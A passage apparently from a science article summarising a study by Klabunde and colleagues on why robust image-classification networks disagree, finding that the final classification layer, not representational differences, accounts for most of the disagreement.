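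Differences in how the networks represented particular images did not explain this. By three of the four measures, two networks were more similar on images they disagreed about than on images they agreed about. The fourth measure, neighbour overlap, was lower for the images they disagreed about, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

The final classification layer explained more of the disagreement between networks. Klabunde and colleagues took the most robust networks, replaced this layer with a new one, and trained only the new layer. The new classifiers agreed with each other more often than the original ones did, even though they were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement. The original classifiers had therefore learned to use similar representations in different ways. The researchers suggest that the last hidden layer settles late in training, which leaves the classifiers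 too little time to converge.
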